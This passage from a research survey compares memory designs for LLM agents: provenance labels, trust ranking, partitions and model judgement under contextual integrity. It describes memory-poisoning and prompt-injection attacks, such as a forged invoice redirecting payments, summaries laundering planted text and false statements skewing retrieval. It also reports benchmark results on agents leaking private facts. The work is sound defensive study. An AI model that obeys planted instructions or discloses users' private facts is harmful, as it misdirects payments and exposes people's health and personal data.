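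| Field | What it records | Example: the agent's summary of an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| owner | who produced the entry | the agent |
| scope | which tasks and sessions may use it | wherever the invoice may be used |
| origins | which other entries it came from | the invoice |
| authority | what its content may justify | Evidence, the lowest level |

Tool results and web pages get the level Evidence, which means the model may read them but the host won't act on them. The user's messages get the highest level, Policy. Stored preferences and a teammate's instruction files fall in between.

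Agents constantly make new memories out of old ones, and a summary can repeat any instruction in the text it summarises. ClawMMU therefore applies an inheritance rule. If the model builds a memory $m$ from inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$, then

$$\text{authority}(m) = \min_i \, \text{authority}(m_i), \qquad \text{scope}(m) = \bigcap_i \, \text{scope}(m_i).$$

A memory derived from several inputs lists all of them as its origins. It gets the lowest authority among them, and the host may use the memory only where it could use every input.

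ClawMMU also treats the model as an input of the lowest authority, because planted text in the context may have influenced anything the model wrote. Every note the model writes is therefore Evidence, even one that accurately records what the user said. Only the owner can raise a note's authority, either by approving the note or by giving approval in advance.

### A forged invoice at the four checks

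Suppose an agent fetches a forged invoice that directs all future payments to an attacker's account. ClawMMU would check labels at four points:

1. *Map* labels content as it enters the context. The invoice came from a tool call, so it becomes Evidence, and nothing written in it can change that.
2. *Derive* labels whatever the model writes to storage. The model summarises the invoice, and the summary inherits the level Evidence.
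3. *Reload* checks stored content when it returns to the context. If the user has reported the invoice as forged in the meantime, the host no longer trusts the summary's stored label and sends the summary through *map* again.
4. *Authorize* checks each tool call. The agent proposes a payment, but the payee traces back to the invoice, so the host refuses unless the owner approves.

The fourth check would stop the payment even if nobody had noticed the forgery and the model believed the invoice completely.

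*Reload* gives every entry a revocation counter that starts at zero and goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the entry. When the model writes a summary, the summary's label records the current counters of all its direct and indirect origins. After the user reports the invoice, its counter is 1 but the summary's label still has 0, which shows that the summary is out of date.

Unlike partitions, this scheme lets the host invalidate a summary without finding every copy in its caches and search indexes, because the host detects a stale copy when something tries to use it. The host keeps the current counters outside its saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint can't make the summary valid again.

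*Authorize* checks the values in a tool call but not the model's decision to make the call. Anything in the context may have influenced that decision, and no label can show how the model reasoned. But the host can trace the source of a value such as a payee's account number. Someone must review each tool in advance and mark every argument as checked, safe to take from any source, or uncovered. The host refuses any call with an uncovered argument. The main remaining risk is that a reviewer marks an argument as safe when it isn't.

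The rule for standing permissions is stricter. If the user has approved a monthly rent payment, the approval applies only when no untrusted content has entered the context in which the assistant proposes the payment. If the assistant had read the morning's mail first, it would have to ask the user before paying.

ClawMMU is a design that nobody has implemented yet. Hu and colleagues plan to run known attacks through it and count how often the owner has to approve something. Evidence for using one store with provenance labels has to come from related systems that people have built.

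### How outside text loses its label

A label is useful only if it survives the agent's rewriting. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how it can be lost. An agent reads a suggestion on a web page and summarises it in memory as something the user usually does. In one set of tests, 99% of a small model's summaries disguised outside content in this way, yet only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action in the next task. Counting only successful attacks would have made those memories look fairly safe.

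Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that two common kinds of defence cannot prevent this laundering. One judges a memory by its content. The other waits until the agent is about to act and then works out which source the memory came from. An attacker has three ways to mislead them:

- The agent summarises the attacker's text in its own words, which makes the text look harmless and breaks the link to its source.
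- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text in its output, so the text seems to come from the tool.
- The attacker plants several items that agree with one another, which looks like independent confirmation.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes the label when the host writes the memory. At that point the host can identify the channel each piece of text arrived through, so it doesn't have to infer anything from the wording. A note based on a web page is labeled untrusted from the start, and rephrasing it later doesn't change the label. A tool's output is also labeled untrusted if any input to the call was untrusted.

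An untrusted memory can supply the payee or recipient for a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm that value, or if the user authorises that exact action. Copies of the attacker's claim don't count as confirmation, however many there are. Louck had a computer enumerate all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and none broke this rule.

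Louck then reproduced four published memory-poisoning attacks and ran them against eight language models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| none | 38.2% |
| working out the source when the agent acts | 19.6% |
| a language model judging the content | 12.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0 of 1,152 |

The agent completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks with TMA-NM, the same number as with no defence. The two middle rows are Louck's own versions of each kind of defence, not the published systems. One of the four attacks plants a dormant instruction to send data out. It succeeded 78% of the time even when the defence worked out the source, the same rate as with no defence.

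TMA-NM depends on correct labels. In a further test, an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources succeeded in 67% of trials, though requiring a third source stopped that attack. Xu and colleagues damaged the labels in their system, which also gives each claim the authority of its least trusted source. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, the host treated those memories as untrusted, so no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

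### When harmless memories get the lowest label

People often ask an assistant to remember something while it is reading an email or a web page. If the host gives the resulting memory the authority of the least trusted item in the context, it labels the user's own words as untrusted.

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran TMA-NM on four language models and withheld every memory derived from outside content. Attacks succeeded in at most 2.7% of cases, but the agent could recall only 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 71.5% to 79.5% without a defence.

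This use of TMA-NM was stricter than Louck's, which restricts actions but lets untrusted memories inform answers. When Li, Kang and colleagues restricted only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded, because they also counted an attack as successful if the answer endorsed the planted claim. Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM does not stop untrusted memories from biasing answers.

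SAFE-Mem itself labels individual claims, and asks what each will be used for. It sorts claims into five kinds by how much they bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A claim $c$ has a kind $\kappa(c)$, which depends on what it says, and an authority $\alpha(c)$, the highest kind its source can establish. The host uses the lower of the two,

$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)),$$

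and loads the claim only if $\lambda(c)$ is at least as high as the kind of claim the request needs.

Suppose a product review falsely says that the user's team has approved the product. The host loads that claim if the user asks what the review said, but leaves it out if the user asks which product the team should buy, because that request needs a preference and a web page can establish only a description. Anything the user explicitly asks the agent to keep gets the user's authority, even if an untrusted document was open at the time.

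On GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem reduced successful attacks from 49.8% to 6.2%, and the agent recalled 85.9% of what users had asked it to keep. This is a much better tradeoff than withholding everything with an untrusted source, but it relies on a language model to judge what each request needs and what the user meant to keep.

The host also has to enforce the labels itself. When SAFE-Mem showed the model forbidden claims with a label attached instead of withholding them, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.2% to 19.6%. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness when they wrote source information into the memory text but checked nothing before a tool call. 29 of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 26 of 30 with ordinary summaries.

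The strictest design is *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), whose main model can't read untrusted memory at all. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory and returns a reference to what it found. The main model can pass the reference to a tool, but the user or a checking model must first confirm the exact value for that tool. Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no unconfirmed value from untrusted memory can reach a sensitive tool. When language models did the confirming, no attack on their benchmark succeeded, but the checkers also rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless values, depending on the models used. In this design, the label partitions memory again, into trusted and untrusted parts.

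### Ranking memories by where they came from

A less strict use of labels is to keep untrusted memories eligible for the context but rank them lower. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The attack added three false statements for each of 120 questions, written like ordinary conversation, and these made up 1.2% of the store. Accuracy on the questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that screens new memories for malicious content accepted all 360 false statements, since a wrong number in an ordinary sentence looks just like a right one.

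Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of several terms, mainly similarity to the question, with weight $w_s$, and trust in the source, with weight $w_t$. The user's own conversations score 0.7 for trust and untrusted content scores 0. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7 \, w_t}{w_s}.$$

The false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. Karunanidhi compared the weights that Aegis shipped with against a stronger setting. In a separate test with no false statements, the true answers themselves came from untrusted sources:

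| Trust weighting | Lead an untrusted memory needs | Accuracy with false statements in the store | Accuracy when the true answers are untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| as shipped | 0.175 | 31.7% | not tested |
| stronger | 0.544 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The shipped setting had no measurable effect. The stronger setting helped against the attack but excluded all untrusted memories, so in the second test the agent didn't retrieve the right memory for any question. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work here, because any weight strong enough to resist the attack would also exclude genuine information. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited share of the context for untrusted memories instead, but has not tested this.

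Checks on actions, such as *authorize*, wouldn't have helped with these questions either, because the agent only gave wrong answers. A user who asks an assistant when an appointment is and gets a planted date is misled even if the assistant makes no tool call.

### Labels compared with separate stores

In one direct comparison, Li, Kang and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem against giving each user a separate memory. They used an agent that answers questions about patient records from a memory shared by several users. In the attack, one user plants misleading examples so that another user's question about one patient retrieves a different patient's records. Both methods stopped every attack, but separating the memories removed 71.4% of what harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

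However, the labels took effect only after the agent had drafted code for the wrong patient, which happened on 72.4% of the victim's questions. The host then refused to run the code. This shows that labels can preserve useful sharing between users, which is a different task from keeping one user's work and health information apart.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji and colleagues (2026) put labels on agents and tools instead of memories and set rules for how information could flow between them. Their system completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT's success rate fell by up to 34% on tasks that needed several tools. Wu and colleagues had found no such loss in their own tests of IsolateGPT, so the result depends heavily on the tasks. IsolateGPT separates apps as well as their memories, so the loss may have little to do with memory.

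### Why authority doesn't keep secrets

These results are mostly about integrity. ClawMMU does not guarantee confidentiality, and authority can't provide it, because the most private facts about a person often come from the most trusted source. If the user typed the diagnosis into the chat, the message has the highest authority, so *authorize* would allow the assistant to quote it in an email.

ClawMMU addresses this with a partition. The host builds each context, called a compartment, for one owner and one scope, and *map* keeps out anything that doesn't belong there. Only the owner can let two compartments share a context, and joining them doesn't raise the authority of anything in either. This keeps private notes out of other tasks if someone has set their scope correctly. As with partitioning by task, the difficulty is that the host must know which task it is working on.

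Labels can also record secrecy directly. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), each sensitive record lists who may receive it, and a summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on. *SPA* (2026) tracks both confidentiality and integrity, so text a model writes is as secret as its most secret input and only as trusted as its least trusted one. Liu's rule for derived memories and Trail of Bits' rule for origins restrict combined material in the same way.

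*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) tried a simpler version for MCP. Each tool gets a "high" or "low" confidentiality label, and a gateway between the host and the servers tracks the session's level. In a case study, the gateway stopped an agent from opening a private code repository after the agent had read a public page with planted instructions. But a person has to set the labels, and two levels allow few distinctions. If the clinic is "high" and both the shop and the mail server are "low", the gateway has to treat the food order and the letter to the employer alike.

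Finer labels have the opposite problem, which researchers call label creep. Each time the model combines sources, the result inherits all their restrictions, until the agent can hardly use it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes this as an unsolved research problem. *AgentKernel* (2026) reduces it by labelling individual memories, so that one untrusted item doesn't taint a whole session. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the others. In its tests, a policy that blocked untrusted calls still stopped all 34 attacks. But if the estimate is wrong and a secrecy label is dropped, the agent could disclose the secret.

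### One store for the three-server assistant

Suppose the three-server assistant uses ClawMMU's labels, with every memory in one compartment. It reads the clinic's letter and saves the diagnosis as Evidence. When the user orders food, the diagnosis is in the context and the assistant chooses gluten-free bread and pasta. The host checks the delivery address and payment details, which come from the user. It allows the order if the person who reviewed the shop's tool marked the choice of products as safe to take from any source. The user doesn't have to set up a project or approve a dietary setting first.

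SAFE-Mem might get this grocery order wrong. The clinic's letter is an outside document, so it can count only as a description of what the clinic wrote, but a memory must count as at least a preference to guide the choice of groceries. The host would therefore leave out the diagnosis unless the user had asked the assistant to remember it.

The planted line in the shop's product description does little harm under ClawMMU. The model may save the line and even try to copy the letter to the outside address. But the address traces back to the product description, so the host refuses to send the copy. If the clinic later corrects the diagnosis, the user can revoke the original letter, and the host will stop trusting every meal plan and shopping note that came from it.

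The design fails on the letter to the employer. The assistant can read the appointment date, which it needs to ask for the right morning off, but it can also read the diagnosis. The host can't require the body of an email to trace back to the user's own words, because the model writes the body and everything it writes counts as Evidence. Unless the user reads and approves each email, the reviewer has to mark the body as safe to fill from any source. The labels then can't keep the diagnosis out of the letter, so keeping it out depends on the model's judgment.

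## The case for shared memory and a model that judges what to use

The designs described so far fix in advance where a memory may go, but most still rely on a language model for the hard cases. AirGapAgent needs one to pick out the facts a task requires, SAFE-Mem needs one to judge what a request calls for, and under ClawMMU's labels the model must still keep the diagnosis out of the letter to the employer. The fourth position makes the model's judgement the main safeguard. The host keeps one memory that the model can read, and the model decides what to use and what to leave unsaid.

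Many assistants already work roughly like this. Newer ones often put everything they have stored about the user at the start of each conversation, with no search step (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, *PersistBench*, 2026).

### Connections that a fixed boundary misses

Browsers had to use fixed boundaries because they couldn't distinguish a tracker's cookie from one set by a sign-in box. An agent's memories are in ordinary language, so a model can read "has coeliac disease" and infer that it matters to a grocery order but not to a request for time off.

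Much of the value of an assistant that knows its user comes from such connections, which the wording of a request often doesn't suggest. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests memories that are essential to a request but don't resemble it. Difficulty finding such memories lowered the leading memory systems' scores from 84.0% to 16.0%, although they could recall the same facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly. A request for a week's groceries doesn't mention a clinic, so a search by meaning may miss the diagnosis even without a partition. A model that can see the whole memory can use general knowledge to connect the diagnosis to the groceries.

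A partition also either loads a fact or doesn't, whereas a discreet person can act on a fact without mentioning it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, distinguishes between memories that silently shape a reply, those the companion states openly, and those it should ask about first. Even an accurate, current and relevant fact can be the wrong thing to bring up. Li (2025), in *Memory as a Service (MaaS)*, proposes that agents sharing memories with one another have a similar choice to withhold an item, reveal it, or pass on a less detailed version. For example, an agent could pass on "gluten-free products only" instead of the diagnosis.

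### Contextual integrity

Like partitioning by task, this position draws on contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. Under this theory, each social setting, such as medicine, work or friendship, has its own norms for passing on information, and passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy. The theory doesn't sort facts into private and public.

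A user might ask an assistant to write two emails to the same employer. The first asks for a morning off, and the employer needs only the date. The second answers a question about dietary requirements before a team lunch, and the user wants the assistant to say "gluten-free". Only the purpose differs, since the sender, the recipient and the person concerned are the same and the facts are closely related. A partition for the mail server would keep those facts out of both emails, and so would a closed Work project or a label limiting the memory's audience to the user.

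*It Takes Two* (2026) turns the theory into an exact condition. For a task $T$, let $A_T$ be the information the task needs and $D_T$ the rest of what the model can see, which it shouldn't disclose. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible replies, the ideal model completes the task and also satisfies

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A_T, D_T, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A_T, T).$$

In other words, it replies as it would if the inappropriate information weren't there. A perfect partition would achieve this by keeping $D_T$ out of the context. But $D_T$ changes with every task, so whoever draws the partition has to decide what is inappropriate for each task, just as the model does.

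The theory doesn't settle who should make this decision. Liu, who proposed the audience rule, wants the memory system to make it, and treats permission "not as a behavior the model should learn". Liu argues that once a forbidden memory is in the context, it is too late for other defences. Whether a model can be trusted with the decision depends on how often it makes mistakes.

### Letters to landlords, doctors and loan officers

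*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, November 2025) tested this with 10 invented people. Each person had about 147 facts, on subjects such as health, money, work, relationships and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model received all of the person's facts and wrote a message to the recipient.

GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task while playing three kinds of people, from very worried about privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so the test leaves out borderline cases. On average, a task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

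| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column shows the share of facts that the model revealed at least once, in any of five attempts at any task where it should have withheld them. This differs from the share of messages that contained a leak, because the figure can only rise as tasks are added. For GPT-5 it was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% with five attempts at each task.

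This is a harsh measure but a reasonable one for persistent memory, since a recipient can't unlearn a fact. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing a fact in one message, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ independent messages is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Many of the errors involved inappropriate details about the right subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. A partition for financial memories wouldn't have helped, because it would contain both kinds of facts. Other leaks crossed subjects. One message to an employer's benefits coordinator included a divorce case number, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus.

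Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks, but the messages then also omitted more of the necessary facts. GPT-5 leaked more as the researchers added inappropriate facts to its memory, so assistants that collect such facts for years may leak more over time. The standard prompt may have encouraged disclosure, however, because it included an instruction to consider the memories when composing the reply.

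### When an old memory intrudes on an answer

PersistBench measures a different failure, in which a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. Only the user reads the answer, so these leaks are intrusive or misleading but disclose nothing to outsiders. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 such cases, each with between 4 and 16 memories. A model failed a case if a memory clearly and inappropriately influenced any of its three answers. Another 100 cases tested whether the model used a memory when it should.

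The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases, with large differences between models:

| Model | Leakage cases failed | Useful-memory cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 12% |

The researchers used a search algorithm to find cases that made models fail, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. The comparison between models is the best evidence for this position. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked much less than most of the others and almost never missed a useful memory. Across all 18 models, the two kinds of failure were only weakly related, so a model can leak less without missing more useful memories.

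### Results from late 2026

Newer models still make these mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks using tools such as email, calendars and documents. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. When the agents attempted each task five times, the rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record.

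These figures also overstate the rate in everyday use. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make the agents more likely to share protected facts, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense without other documents, though no instruction asked for those facts. The agents found the facts in the apps rather than in persistent memory, but the decision about what to pass on is the same in both cases.

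Leak rates varied greatly with the kind of information. On average, agents leaked personal preferences in 84.7% of cases and booking details in 76.5%, but credit-card information in only 17.1%. They usually protected information that looks like a secret in any setting, but often leaked facts whose sensitivity depends on the setting, which are the focus of contextual integrity.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, report newer results on PersistBench's leakage cases, with failure rates of 44.0% for Qwen3.7-Max, 37.0% for Kimi-K2.6 and 9.5% for MiniMax-M3. They used a different model to judge the answers than the original study did, but GPT-OSS-120B had similar failure rates in both (59.5% in the original and 64.0% in the newer one). An earlier MiniMax model failed 33.5% of the leakage cases in the original study, so at least one model family seems to have improved a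 lot within a year.

Small models may not be able to judge what to share at all. In *MemArena* (2026), Qwen3-8B disclosed between 94% and 98% of what it should have refused to share. Telling it who was asking, and how close that person was to the owner, made no difference.

Judgement can also fail when the model writes the memory. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested how an instruction to prioritise speed in one harmless task affected later tasks. When GPT-5.6 had saved a note about the instruction, its rate of unsafe actions in later tasks rose from 7% to 29% in one comparison and from 18% to 30% in another. When it had the transcript of the same session instead, the rate stayed near its usual level. Only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes and 6% of the Claude models' notes tied the priority to the original task, so a model relying on the notes usually couldn't tell which setting the instruction came from.

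### Training a model to be discreet

Supporters of shared memory can reply that nobody trained most of these models for this skill. An earlier method, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, used reinforcement learning on only 700 invented examples. The reward was the share of necessary facts included in the reply minus the share of inappropriate facts included. The method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure, and the improvement carried over to tests with tool calls.

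*It Takes Two* argues that a single score is too coarse, because it doesn't tell the model which facts it got wrong or why. Its method, SELFCI, gives more detailed feedback:

1. The model receives practice tasks in which each fact already has a label, and it explains why it should or shouldn't disclose that fact.
2. Two copies of the model act as teachers. One reads the reasons for sharing, and the other reads the reasons for withholding.
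3. The model being trained writes a reply without seeing either set of reasons.
4. Training moves its probabilities for each next word closer to both teachers' probabilities.

If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from a teacher's, training minimises

$$\lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{share}}) + (1 - \lambda) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{withhold}}),$$

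usually with $\lambda = 0.5$. The best solution gives a word a high probability only if both teachers find it reasonably likely.

On CIMemories, Qwen3-4B-Instruct without further training had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, and the version trained by reinforcement learning had revealed about 21%. With SELFCI, the figure stayed below 5%. SELFCI hardly reduced the use of necessary facts on the test set from the earlier reinforcement-learning work (65.8% to 64.1%), which suggests that it didn't just make the model say less.

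The improvement was much smaller on PrivacyLens, a test with tool-using agents that differed from the training data. The trained model still leaked in 47.1% of cases, down from 56.6%. The researchers checked only final replies, not tool calls or memory updates, and left hostile instructions to future work. SELFCI shows that a small model can be trained to be more discreet, but a host couldn't rely on that model to keep a diagnosis private.

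### Judging memories before the main model sees them

Liu and Ding separate two decisions that the other tests combine: which memories enter the context (*admission*) and how they are worded and arranged in the prompt (*presentation*). In their example, a memory records that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. This may justify a less basic answer to "How do I buy bitcoin?", but it doesn't show that bitcoin would be a good new investment, and it shouldn't be used in a conversation about a CV.

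In their design, a language model reads the request together with all the retrieved memories. For each memory, it records the type (such as fact, belief or preference), whom it concerns and whether it is still current. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to these labels and leaves unsuitable memories out of the prompt. One version judges whole entries, and the other first splits each entry into separate claims.

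On a benchmark of 1,200 questions about stored preferences, the version that judges whole entries reduced failures from 46.2% to 39.5%, and the version that judges separate claims reduced them to 37.4%. Most of the benefit came on questions with an objective answer, where the second version cut failures from 45.2% to 20.4%. But both versions also discarded preferences that the assistant should have used. Such failures rose from 14.7% to 22.3% with the first version and 20.0% with the second. Liu and Ding had set a target beforehand of at least a 10-point improvement with no more than a 3-point loss of accuracy on any task. The second version improved by 8.8 points and missed both parts of the target.

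Which memories were admitted mattered more than how they were presented. Two ways of arranging the same admitted memories under headings made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, leakage fell from 42.5% to 25.0% when the researchers admitted fewer memories and kept the presentation fixed. This weakens the case for letting the main model read everything, though a model still decides what to admit.

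### Relevance isn't permission

An assistant with a large memory can't always load all of it, so many hosts load whatever is most similar to the request. Li tested whether similarity also indicates that a memory is safe to share, using 200 invented scenarios in which agents cooperate, with 2,274 shareable items and 1,456 private ones. The AUROC was 0.570, meaning that a randomly chosen shareable item was more similar to the task than a randomly chosen private one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retrieval by similarity exposed 53.0% of the private items.

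*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) therefore judges relevance and admissibility separately. A memory is usable only if it is both. An admissible memory is within scope, permitted by policy and in the right state for the question, so that an outdated fact isn't treated as current. If none of these conditions has failed but any is still unknown, the answer is "unresolved" instead of yes.

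This is a strong objection to similarity search but a weaker one to a model that reads the memories and takes the recipient into account. When Li asked a language model to choose what to share, it leaked 54.4% of the private items under a prompt that only encouraged helpfulness. A prompt that set out the norms of contextual integrity reduced this to 32.6%, still about a third, and the model also shared slightly more of what it should have. In CIMemories, by contrast, general warnings about privacy made the messages less complete. Spelling out the norms therefore seems to work better than asking for caution.

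### Secrets made of harmless facts

Judging memories one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. Later, the user comes across a public directory which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of the three facts is sensitive alone, but together they show that the user has counselling there that day. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention this even though the list doesn't need it.

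The researchers built a benchmark, MemJoin, from 288 such cases and tested six memory systems, mostly with small open models. With Qwen3.5-9B writing the answers, the assistant disclosed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers named the service, the place and the date and linked them to the right person. When the model had the complete conversations instead of retrieved memories, it disclosed the full secret in 22.9% of cases.

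No label written at the time of storage could have marked these facts as secret, because the secret didn't exist yet. A partition would help if the pieces happened to fall on different sides of it. For a shared memory, the researchers tried several remedies on two of the systems:

- A stronger privacy instruction cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with one system but barely changed it with the other (13.9% to 13.2%).
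- Removing names and codes that linked one record to another cut it to 1.4% and 5.6%, though answers became less helpful on some tasks.
- Loading only one memory at a time stopped disclosure entirely, but the assistant completed fewer tasks.
- A second model that checked each answer before release almost eliminated disclosure, without lowering overall task completion.

The last result favours this position because the safeguard is again a model's judgement. However, the checking model received information about what each task permitted, and a host would need a source for that information.

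### What five commercial assistants kept and disclosed

Shared memory is easier to defend if users can see the memories the model is judging. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *ForgetMeNot*, audited free accounts on five services in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users with about 83 personal facts each and mentioned those facts in ordinary chats without asking the assistant to remember them. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They compared the memories each service showed the user with what the assistant could recall when asked about each fact. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

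| Assistant | Facts shown to the user | Facts recalled when asked one by one | Direct questions that still revealed the fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | none | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | none | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

On average, the assistants recalled 21 percentage points more of the facts than they showed on their memory pages. A user who found nothing about their health there could be wrong to conclude that the assistant had no such information. When the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts instead of 39.8%, and Claude stored 47.0% instead of 31.3%.

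The audit also tested whether stored facts could leave the service. Only Gemini would send an email on its own in these tests. In 31.9% of attempts, its email to an outside recipient contained the fact being tested, which nobody had mentioned in that session. It disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage, though it mostly protected identity numbers and similar details. This was a proof of concept that assumed a hostile or careless prompt, so it shows that such disclosure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens to real users.

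### One memory for the clinic, the shop and the employer

With a shared memory, the three-server assistant reads the clinic's letter, saves the diagnosis and can use it in later tasks. It orders gluten-free bread and pasta without the user setting anything up, and the shop receives only the order. When the employer asks about food for the team lunch, the assistant can answer "gluten-free". Closed partitions would block that answer until the user made an exception.

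The letter asking for a morning off is riskier. The assistant needs the appointment date, which is next to the diagnosis in its context. A good model would probably leave the diagnosis out most of the time. But the request concerns a clinic, so health is the relevant subject, and CIMemories found many of its leaks within the relevant subject. If each message to the employer independently had a 2% chance of mentioning the diagnosis, the chance of at least one disclosure in 40 messages would be about 55%.

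The line planted in the shop's product page can affect the most tasks under this design, because the false preference can enter the context for every email the assistant writes. A model that applied contextual integrity well might notice that a stranger has no ordinary reason to receive copies of all the user's correspondence. But the model already misjudged the line when it saved it, and the saved note now looks like the user's own wish.

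## Does a partition hold when one model reads several of them?

When tracker.com's script runs inside foo.com, the browser opens only the store for that pair of sites, so no script can read the foo.com and bar.com stores together and then choose what to write in each. An agent's model often can, because a task that involves both the clinic and the shop brings both partitions' memories into one context. Anything the model writes next can draw on both.

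### How the diagnosis crosses

Suppose the three-server assistant has an enforced partition for each server, and the host opens each partition only for tasks that use its server. The user asks the assistant to plan a week of meals that follow the clinic's advice and order the food.

1. The task uses both servers, so the host opens both partitions. The diagnosis enters the context alongside the user's past orders.
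2. The model searches the shop's catalogue for "bread suitable for coeliac disease". "Gluten-free bread" would have worked as well, but the partition has no control over the wording.
3. The shop's server returns a list of products under a heading that repeats the search.
4. The model writes a note, "buys food for coeliac disease". The host files it under the shop because it came from the shop's reply.
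5. A month later, the user asks for an ordinary grocery order. The host opens only the shop's partition, and the diagnosis is in it.

The host followed its rule at every step. If the user now deletes everything in the clinic's partition, the copy in the shop's partition remains. The shop's server also has a record of the search that the host can't delete.

This resembles UID smuggling, in which a link carries a tracker's identifier for a user from one site to another. But smuggling needs the tracker's code on both sites, while here the model carried the diagnosis across without either server doing anything wrong. A diagnosis is also harder to filter out than an identifier, since "can't eat wheat, barley or rye" reveals nearly as much as the name of the disease. It also discloses private information directly, while a smuggled identifier only helps a tracker join records it already has.

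The fact can also travel further than the first crossing. Let $F(p)$ be the set of servers whose information partition $p$ might contain. At first each partition contains only its own server's information, so $F(p) = \{p\}$. If a session opens a set of partitions $S$ and the host saves new notes in all of them, then afterwards, for every $p$ in $S$,

$$F_{\text{new}}(p) = \bigcup_{q \in S} F(q).$$

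Suppose the user later asks the assistant to email a shop receipt to a friend:

| After this session | Clinic's partition may contain | Shop's partition may contain | Mail partition may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | clinic | shop | mail |
| meal order (clinic and shop open) | clinic, shop | clinic, shop | mail |
| receipt (shop and mail open) | clinic, shop | clinic, shop, mail | clinic, shop, mail |

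The host never opened the clinic and mail partitions together, yet the diagnosis may now be in the context when the assistant writes to the employer. This is the worst case, since the model won't copy every fact into every note, but the host can no longer rule it out by checking which partitions it opened.

### What happened to the same-origin policy

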